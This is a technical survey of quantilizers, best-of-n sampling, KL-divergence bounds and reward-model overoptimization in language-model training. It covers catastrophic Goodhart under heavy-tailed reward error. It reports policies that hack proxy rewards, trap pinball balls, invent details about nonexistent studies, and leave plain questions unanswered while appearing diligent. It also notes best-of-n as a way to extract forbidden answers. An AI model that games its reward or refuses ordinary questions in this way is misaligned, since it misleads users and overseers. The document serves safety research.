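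Capping the likelihood ratio at 1/q also limits the KL to at most ln(1/q), but a positive KL budget, however small, does not cap the ratio. A KL budget alone would have to be about 0.00036 nats to keep the probability of the disaster at 0.01%, which is almost 13,000 times smaller than 4.6 nats.

The cap on actions also applies to their outcomes, even in a random environment. The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all actions, of the probability of the action times the chance that it leads to that outcome. So if no action becomes more than 100 times as probable, no outcome does either.

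### Best-of-n sampling

Using an exact quantilizer requires knowing where the best 1% begins. Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers without further training, avoids this requirement. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its reference probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, so any expected harm can rise by at most a factor of n.

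In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact best-of-n distribution when no two answers have the same reward. Let F be the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. They also prove that the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Many earlier papers gave this formula as the exact value.

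The table compares the methods when the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy. The disaster is the event that the learned policy makes most likely, out of all events with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy.

| Policy | KL from reference | Largest ratio | Chance of the disaster | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantilizer | 4.6 nats | 100 | 0.01% | 2.7 standard deviations |
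| Best-of-100 | 3.6 nats | 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Highest-reward policy with a KL of 4.6 | 4.6 nats | no limit | 4.3% | 3.0 standard deviations |
| Any policy with a KL of 4.6 | 4.6 nats | no limit | up to 38% | up to 3.0 standard deviations |

In this example, the cap lowers proxy reward by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the best policy with the same KL, and makes the disaster more than 400 times less likely. Best-of-100 gets slightly less proxy reward than the quantilizer because, 37% of the time, none of its 100 draws falls in the top 1%.

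Beirami and colleagues also study a threshold method, which keeps drawing answers until one reaches a set score. If a reference answer passes with probability w, this is a quantilizer with q = w. It needs 1/w draws on average, and its KL is ln(1/w). They conclude that best-of-n wins more often at the same KL. At 3.6 nats, best-of-100 beats a fresh reference answer 99.0% of the time, and the threshold method does so 98.7% of the time. However, the threshold method then caps the likelihood ratio at 37, while best-of-100 caps it at 100. If both have a cap of 100, the threshold method wins 99.5% of the time. So which method looks better depends on whether one measures closeness to the reference by KL or by the largest likelihood ratio.

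A practical weakness of the threshold program is that w differs from prompt to prompt. If only one answer in a million passes on some prompt, the program keeps drawing until it finds one, and the likelihood ratio for that answer is a million. Best-of-n caps the ratio at n on every prompt.

The formula ln n − (n−1)/n is accurate when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, or 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ of one in a million. The formula is loose when the best answer is a common one. With two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues saw this overestimate with Gemma 9B, an open language model from Google. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a question about the capital of France, it had already appeared at n of about 20.

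Best-of-n can make a rare answer much more common even when the true KL is low. Another of their examples has five possible answers, and the one with the highest reward has a reference probability of one in 10,000. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the true KL is only 1.8. Best-of-1,000 returns the rare answer 9.5% of the time, about 950 times as often as the reference does. If that answer scores well because of a flaw in the reward model, the ratio bound of 1,000 is a far better guide to the danger than the KL.

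### Conditions for the guarantee

The reference policy has to be very safe. A disaster with a probability of 1% under the reference may become certain under a 1% quantilizer, and MIRI stresses how much depends on the choice of reference. An attacker can also choose the reward that ranks the samples, and Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n is then an effective way to get forbidden answers out of a model. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws.

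The cost theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, meaning that no action is better than its proxy reward indicates. Carey relaxes this. He splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference and never exceeds some c. The true reward of a quantilizer is then at least

its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1−q)/q.

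The last term can be large. Suppose that 99% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 99. These average to zero under the reference, so k is 0. If the harmful actions happen to have the highest proxy rewards, a 1% quantilizer chooses only those and loses 99 every time. According to MIRI, Taylor herself had shown that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Carey proves that quantilizing loses its advantage if hidden benefits have no upper limit. The best guarantee then comes from plain imitation or, if hidden losses are limited, from the better of imitation and plain maximisation.

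Repeated choices weaken the cap quickly. Suppose a disaster requires three choices in a row, each of which the reference makes 1% of the time, so that its probability under the reference is one in a million. A 1% quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step may make all three choices with certainty, because three caps of 100 multiply to a million. The trajectory KL is then 13.8 nats, and a KL budget that large no longer limits the disaster's probability. If a chatbot uses best-of-16 for each of ten replies, the cap for the whole conversation is about a trillion.

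A quantilizer that ranks complete three-step plans and picks from the best 1% keeps the cap at 100, so the probability of the disaster stays at or below 0.01%. It must fix its plan, including how it will react to chance events, before the first step. Quantilizing each choice separately is safe if each choice causes its own harm, the harms add up, and no choice affects later situations. The expected harm from each choice then rises at most a hundredfold, and so does the total.

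The same difficulty arises when many copies act at once, because the harm can depend on what the other copies do. Suppose human financial advisers tell a client to sell everything 0.5% of the time. A 1% quantilizer may give this advice half the time, and the expected damage to one client rises at most a hundredfold. If 10,000 copies each advise a different client, about 5,000 clients may sell on the same day and cause a crash. Among 10,000 independent human advisers, about 50 would give that advice, and 5,000 practically never would. The cap for one copy therefore does not cover the crash.

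### Quantilizing a language model

The LessWrong overview describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but best-of-n sampling from a language model comes close to being a quantilizer. Researchers disagree about how much safety it provides. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that it provides little at a given level of capability.

Jermyn's reference policy is a model trained on human text, with a prompt that asks how a good person would carry out the task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a randomly chosen good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Picking the best of many samples makes both more likely. The selected texts come to resemble the work of exceptionally capable people, whose plans can do more harm, or even the work of a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.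 Selection also takes a lot of computation, because its power grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Picking out one answer in a million takes about a million samples, and Jermyn suspects that training larger models for longer would be a better use of the computation.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, rather than to make generative models safer. They suit cases where the human data are safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter considered unsafe training data a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and filtering. They also suggested that training a second model on the filtered answers might make repeated sampling unnecessary.

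How useful the cap is depends on how often the model already solves the task. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts and the reward reliably identifies solutions, a 1% quantilizer succeeds every time. A one-in-a-million disaster then has a probability of at most one in 10,000, and reaches that level only if it also scores well. But if the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer strong enough to find the solution reliably puts no useful cap on the probability of disaster. Jermyn's argument is therefore strongest for the tasks he has in mind, which are beyond human ability.

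The cost theorem allows the hidden cost of an action (its proxy reward minus its true reward) to be arbitrarily large, as long as the average cost under the reference is finite. Another commenter wrongly objected that the guarantee fails if this cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed. The hidden benefit is what needs a limit, as in Carey's version. In practice, anyone who estimates the average cost from samples can easily miss a huge cost that is very rare.

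Another suggestion was to train the model on its own outputs, so that its standard of ordinary good work rises gradually. If each round uses only the best answers, the caps multiply over the rounds, as they do over repeated choices. This did not reassure Jermyn either, because he could imagine a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward was deliberately flawed. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy rewarded forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score shown in the game, while the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reference policies were human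 players, with 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games respectively.

Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the best fraction of the recorded games, ranked by proxy reward. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy. The maximising agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximising agents in every task.

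Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Hopper quantilizers with larger q did not substantially improve on imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse than it. The paper's abstract implies a more favourable comparison by reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Of the three tasks, the cost theorem applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there is never positive.

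Small samples may explain part of this. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from. The networks also only approximate the distribution they imitate, so the ratio cap need not hold for them. It did not hold in Hopper, where the human players could only push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained networks applied the average of the pushes they predicted. The robot therefore made movements that no human player could have made, so the likelihood ratio for those movements is infinite. The robot's success shows that imitating the best games can work well, but the cap cannot explain it.

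## Measured overoptimization of reward models in language-model training

Carey built the flaws into his proxy rewards by hand, but in RLHF they arise because a reward model fitted to a limited number of human judgements scores some answers too highly. Training then steers the policy towards those answers. Overoptimization begins when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the KL divergence from the reference policy at which this happens.

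### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring true reward would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the answers with both the proxy and gold models. Gold reward averages 0 under the reference policy, and its unit is one standard deviation.

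One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

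### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the averages with two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They fit the constants α and β separately for each method and each proxy. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Average gold reward | Position of the peak | Height of the peak | Back at the reference's level |
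|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | at 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) | at 7.4 times the peak's KL |

With best-of-n, losing the entire gain in gold reward takes a very large number of samples. If gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples, it returns to the reference policy's level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

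Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small divergences, and Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. It fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. There is therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact shape of the fall.

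Newer language models show the same pattern as those of 2022. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. With the paper's proposed method, which lowers the scores of unusual answers, accuracy keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained story-writing models against AI judges. In one run, the policy's rating under a larger gold judge reached 803 points, then fell to 501 by the end.

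Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the average true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. A counterexample is a case where the only right answers are those between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n is then right 49% of the time at n = 1, 92% at n = 5, 5.5% at n = 500 and almost always at n = 100,000. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

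Khalaf and colleagues used proxies with 44 million parameters and found that the best n varied from proxy to proxy. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was the unmodified reference. HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak in true reward, needs a set of answers with true-reward scores because the proxy reward keeps rising both before and after that peak.

### A ceiling on the gain

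The square root of KL in these curves also appears in Mroueh's bound from the first section. If the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy (no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ), its average can rise or fall by at most σ√(2 · KL), or about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of 10 nats and nearly reaches this limit, gaining about 4.3 standard deviations if the reward is normally distributed. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit. Only a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails would raise it.

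The theorem limits how far reward can rise but does not guarantee that it will rise. If the true reward also has sub-Gaussian tails with σ = 1, a policy at 10 nats may be up to 4.5 standard deviations better or worse than the reference. Whether it is better or worse depends on the proxy's errors, which the KL divergence does not measure.

Mroueh adds assumptions about the proxy reward's errors. For best-of-n, he assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every answer. The upper bound on the true gain is then at most 2ε above the proxy's upper bound. The same reasoning gives a more useful lower bound, which is the proxy gain minus 2ε. If ε is half a standard deviation, a proxy gain of 4.3 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 3.3. However, the assumption covers every possible answer, including the strange ones that optimization can find, so testing the proxy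 on typical answers cannot establish it.

For reinforcement learning, Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates more and more as the policy moves away from the reference. The bound on true reward is then

σ√(2 · KL of the proxy's optimal policy) − δ · KL of the true reward's optimal policy,

where δ is the rate at which the overestimation grows. If the two divergences are similar, this has the same shape as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues. Mroueh presents it as an explanation of the fall in gold reward, but the fall comes from the assumed overestimation, and measuring δ would require the true reward.

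Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimising this proxy selects partly for noise, but a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. That share is one half if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance. Such noise can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers may keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Noise with heavier tails is another possible cause, and a separate theory covers it.

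### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxy reward models can be optimized further before gold reward starts to fall. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Even a small drop in β moves the peak considerably. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 7 nats with a gain of 1.4 standard deviations. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.8. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

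Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

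Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√( 2 · min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The KL part is Mroueh's ceiling. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among 2pM answers gains no more than the formula allows. Raising the KL budget above about ln(pM) therefore brings no further gain, and collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats. Because p is unknown for real reward models, the formula shows how fast the budget may grow with the data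 but not how large it should be.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew with √(ln M), and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. The theory also does not account for the fall in gold reward, because its proof assumes a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, and with such a proxy true reward levels off instead of declining.

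Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new labels and training a fresh proxy at k equally spaced points during policy training would add βd · ln k to the final gold reward. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same with each new proxy and that the distances d add up.

They also guessed that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, and found weak evidence for this. The results of Raychev and colleagues are evidence against it as a general rule. Their judges compared two stories, and some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge had also been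 trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The evidence is further limited because the gold judge agrees with the votes of Reddit readers on only 79% of story pairs. Larger judges generally produced better policies, as larger proxies did in 2022, and this held even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

### The same KL under two methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result. Its gold reward rose and fell more slowly per nat, so reinforcement learning could still be improving the policy at a KL where best-of-n was past its peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare methods.

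All of the divergence in best-of-n comes from selecting for proxy reward, while reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose a policy learns to begin every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses once in 1,000 answers, and that the phrase affects neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. This change produces a divergence of 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only 5.9 nats, but it exploits the proxy's errors more because it always returns the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000.

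Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n caps the likelihood ratio. At equal KL, it may therefore protect better against a rare disaster, such as a particular forbidden answer, even if its average gold reward is lower.

KL grows with the logarithm of the number of samples in best-of-n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does when many small updates point in the same direction. Proxy reward was a better scale for comparing the two methods, because their curves of gold reward against proxy reward looked much more alike than their curves against KL. Reinforcement learning gained less gold reward at first for the same proxy reward, but it reached a higher peak. In the LessWrong discussion *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reply on behalf of the team explains that they chose KL mostly because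 earlier work had used it.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then repeated it with penalties of several sizes. At a given KL, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward but not measurably more gold reward. One would expect this if the additional proxy reward came entirely from the proxy's errors.

The KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. In a run without a penalty, gold reward first rises and then falls as KL grows. A run with a penalty follows the same curve but stops where the penalty for another nat of KL would exceed the proxy reward gained. A developer who stops the unpenalised run at that KL gets the same gold reward. The penalty prevents overoptimization only if it stops the policy before the peak in gold reward, and a developer cannot locate that peak from the proxy reward or the KL.

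Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO keeps each policy close to the previous one, which slowed the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. The researchers did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

Newer experiments are partly consistent with these findings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge with four penalty coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1. The policies exploited the judge to a similar degree with all four coefficients, according to a stronger gold judge. If the penalty works like early stopping, apparently none of the coefficients was large enough to stop training before the policies exploited the judge.

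In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with a penalty coefficient of 0.005. Gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, ending at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the penalty, because the drop was 0.067 with a coefficient of 0.001 and at most 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. Early stopping would produce the same pattern, since a stronger penalty makes the policy stop changing sooner. Showing that the penalty does more than early stopping would require comparing gold reward at equal KL.

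Other changes to training can improve gold reward at a given KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Resets worked better than a weaker penalty towards the original reference, and longer training between resets gave more gold reward for the same KL. The early-stopping result therefore concerns the size of the penalty and does not imply that all training methods give the same curve of gold reward against KL. The drawback is that, after a reset, the penalty no longer holds the policy close to the initial model.

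Behaviour can also change greatly while gold reward stays level. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The Qwen proxy gave higher reward to confident detail. After training against it, the rate at which models invented details when asked about nonexistent studies, laws and towns rose from 83% to 97% for one model and from 95% to 100% for the other. The Llama proxy gave higher reward to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look an answer up. After training against it, the share of plain factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one model and from 21% to 98% for the other.

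## Heavy-tailed reward error: high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Independent, normally distributed error in a reward model only slows the growth of true reward, but heavy-tailed error can stop it. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true reward is light-tailed, such a policy gets almost no more of it than the reference does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

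The proxy reward U is the sum of the true reward V and an error X. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive λ, the probability that it exceeds t, multiplied by exp(λt), grows without limit as t increases. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### Moving a little probability a long way

The proof of their Theorem 1 constructs the policy directly. Let q(t) be the probability that the reference policy earns a proxy reward above t, and let c be the desired gain. Scale up all outcomes above t by one common factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t, and scale down all other outcomes evenly. The average reward then rises by

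(c/t − q(t)) · (average reward above t − average reward below t).

The average above t is more than t, and the average below t is at most the reference's average μ, so the rise is at least (c/t − q(t)) · (t − μ). This bound tends to c as t grows, because t · q(t) tends to zero whenever μ is finite.

The KL divergence has one term for the outcomes above t and one for the rest:

KL = (c/t) ln( (c/t) / q(t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − q(t)) ).

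The second term is negative once c/t exceeds q(t), so the KL is at most c · ln(1/q(t)) / t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the gain can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose that q(t) = t⁻², and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The reference policy gets a reward above one million once in a trillion episodes, and its average reward in those episodes is two million. The new policy gets a reward that high once in 100,000 episodes. Its overall average reward is about 20 higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.00015 nats. With t = 10⁹ and c = 1,000, the gain is 2,000 and the KL divergence is only 0.00003 nats.

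The table gives the KL of the same construction for four kinds of tail, with c = 10. The average reward rises by 10 to 20 in every case.

| Probability of a reward above t | Tail | KL with t = 1,000 | KL with t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻² | heavy | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| exp(−√t) | heavy | 0.26 nats | 0.01 nats |
| exp(−t) | light | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| normal, standard deviation 1 | light | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

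Other ways to raise the average of a light-tailed reward require less KL divergence, but the amount is never close to zero. For the normal distribution, shifting the whole distribution requires the least, at 50 nats to raise the average by 10.

A KL penalty does not remove the incentive either. A gain of 20 for 0.00015 nats raises the penalised objective at any penalty coefficient β below about 130,000. At a higher β, some larger t still raises it, so the objective has no maximum.

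### What happens to the true reward

Theorem 3 applies this construction to language models. The outcomes are complete answers, and the construction makes high-reward answers more likely. A next-token policy can produce any such distribution over answers because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. The proof relies on this determinism, which environments with chance events lack.

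Theorem 2 shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small. This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula in the first section. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the bound σ√(2 · KL) is 0.017σ at 0.00015 nats, so in the worked example the true reward hardly changes while the proxy reward rises by 20. The argument does not require X and V to be independent.

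Ruling out a large fall in true reward would also require a light lower tail. If the upper tail of V is heavy too, a KL bound limits neither the true reward nor the error. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that presented these theorems before the paper, one of its authors says true reward could then end up anywhere. They expect the error to have the heavier tail, because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high values.

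Training may not find the policies that the theorems describe. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both become very large, in which case true reward may rise as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a target value, as developers often do. A policy can use a fixed amount of KL to give better answers or to hack more often. If the best hack has a proxy reward of a million and a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy, using one nat to make it more likely raises the average proxy reward by more than 40,000. Using one nat to improve quality raises it by at most 1.4 if V has a standard deviation of 1. A policy that maximises the proxy would therefore use almost all of the available KL on the hack.

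### Independent errors with light tails

Theorem 4, the positive result, states that if X and V are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The formal statement omits the assumption, made elsewhere in the paper, that X and V are independent.

If X and V are independent, the result follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each outcome's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). Since U = X + V, this factor splits into exp(X/β), which changes only the distribution of X, and exp(V/β), which changes only the distribution of V. V therefore has the same distribution as it would if the reward model made no errors. If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, its average under the optimal policy is 1/β. The errors still add to the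 KL divergence, and they account for half of it if X and V have the same reference distribution.

The printed proof is circular. It splits the average of V at the median of U, which leaves half of the average of V on the right-hand side. It then sets that half to infinity, which is what it had to prove. The factorisation gives a valid proof, because the average of the reweighted V rises towards the upper limit of V as β falls.

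"Light-tailed" is also too weak a condition. The optimum at a given β exists only if the average of exp(U/β) under the reference is finite. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves the formula for finite sets of policies and outcomes, where this average is always finite. With an exponential tail, it is finite only for large enough β. Suppose the error X exceeds x with probability exp(−x) and the true reward V is standard normal. At β = 1.01, the average true reward has risen by 0.99 and the average error is 101. At β ≤ 1, no optimum exists. The average true reward therefore never rises by more than one unit, although both tails are light. Theorem 4 holds if the average of exp(U/β) is finite for every positive β, as it is for normal distributions.

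Kwa and colleagues also study quantilizers, which sample from all outcomes with U above a threshold t. If the error X is heavy-tailed and independent of V, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of V returns to the reference's level as t rises (Theorem 5), because a very high sum of the two nearly always comes from an extreme error. For a standard normal V and an error with tail t⁻², a 1% quantilizer raises true reward by about 0.2 and a 0.01% quantilizer by only about 0.02. In Theorem 6, true reward instead grows without limit, but this requires the tail of X to fall faster than any exponential.

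Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n and got results consistent with these two theorems. They drew V and X independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X, and varied n from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true reward never rose noticeably.

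### Errors that depend on true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It therefore has a light tail and averages zero at every value of V. Yet nearly all of the highest proxy rewards come from outcomes with V between −1 and 1, because only those outcomes have errors.

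The paper says the average true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, which would erase the whole gain. The correct limit is 1, because among these outcomes, the ones with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The example still shows that true reward can stop growing. If errors occur only when V is between −1 and 0, the limit is 0, the value the paper gives. If they occur only when V is between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, and strong optimization makes the policy worse than the reference.

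*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect for the KL-penalised optimum. Reward error multiplies the probability of each level of true quality by a factor that depends on how the error varies at that level. If the error is independent of quality, the factor is the same at every level and cancels. If the error varies more among mediocre answers, the factor shifts probability towards them.

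### The tails of real reward models

A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so the reward over those outputs always has a maximum. Heavy tails therefore matter in practice only if they extend to large enough rewards.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the sense of Theorem 1. On 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. The Llama test is more relevant because the theorem concerns rewards under a reference policy, and nobody uses random tokens as a reference.

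A sample of 16,000 will probably miss any outcome rarer than about one in 16,000, but the worked example depends on outcomes with a one-in-a-trillion probability. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an adversarial method that searches for high-reward sequences by changing tokens step by step to raise the score.

The best sequence the search found scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward. (The 0.026 assumes that Llama's average reward is −0.33. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would give 0.019.) A sequence this improbable would need a reward of about 1,340 to raise average reward by one unit per nat of KL divergence. The search therefore found nothing like catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered a tiny part of the more than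 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Light-tailed proxy scores suggest light-tailed error, because heavy-tailed error would make the scores heavy-tailed too unless true reward cancelled its extremes. But light-tailed scores do not show that the error is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

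*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons for caution about such measurements. Zhou estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for four language models. The index is positive for power-law tails (0.5 for t⁻²), zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. On the raw scores, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, even though the scores cannot exceed 1. After a transformation that removes the limit, they were between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

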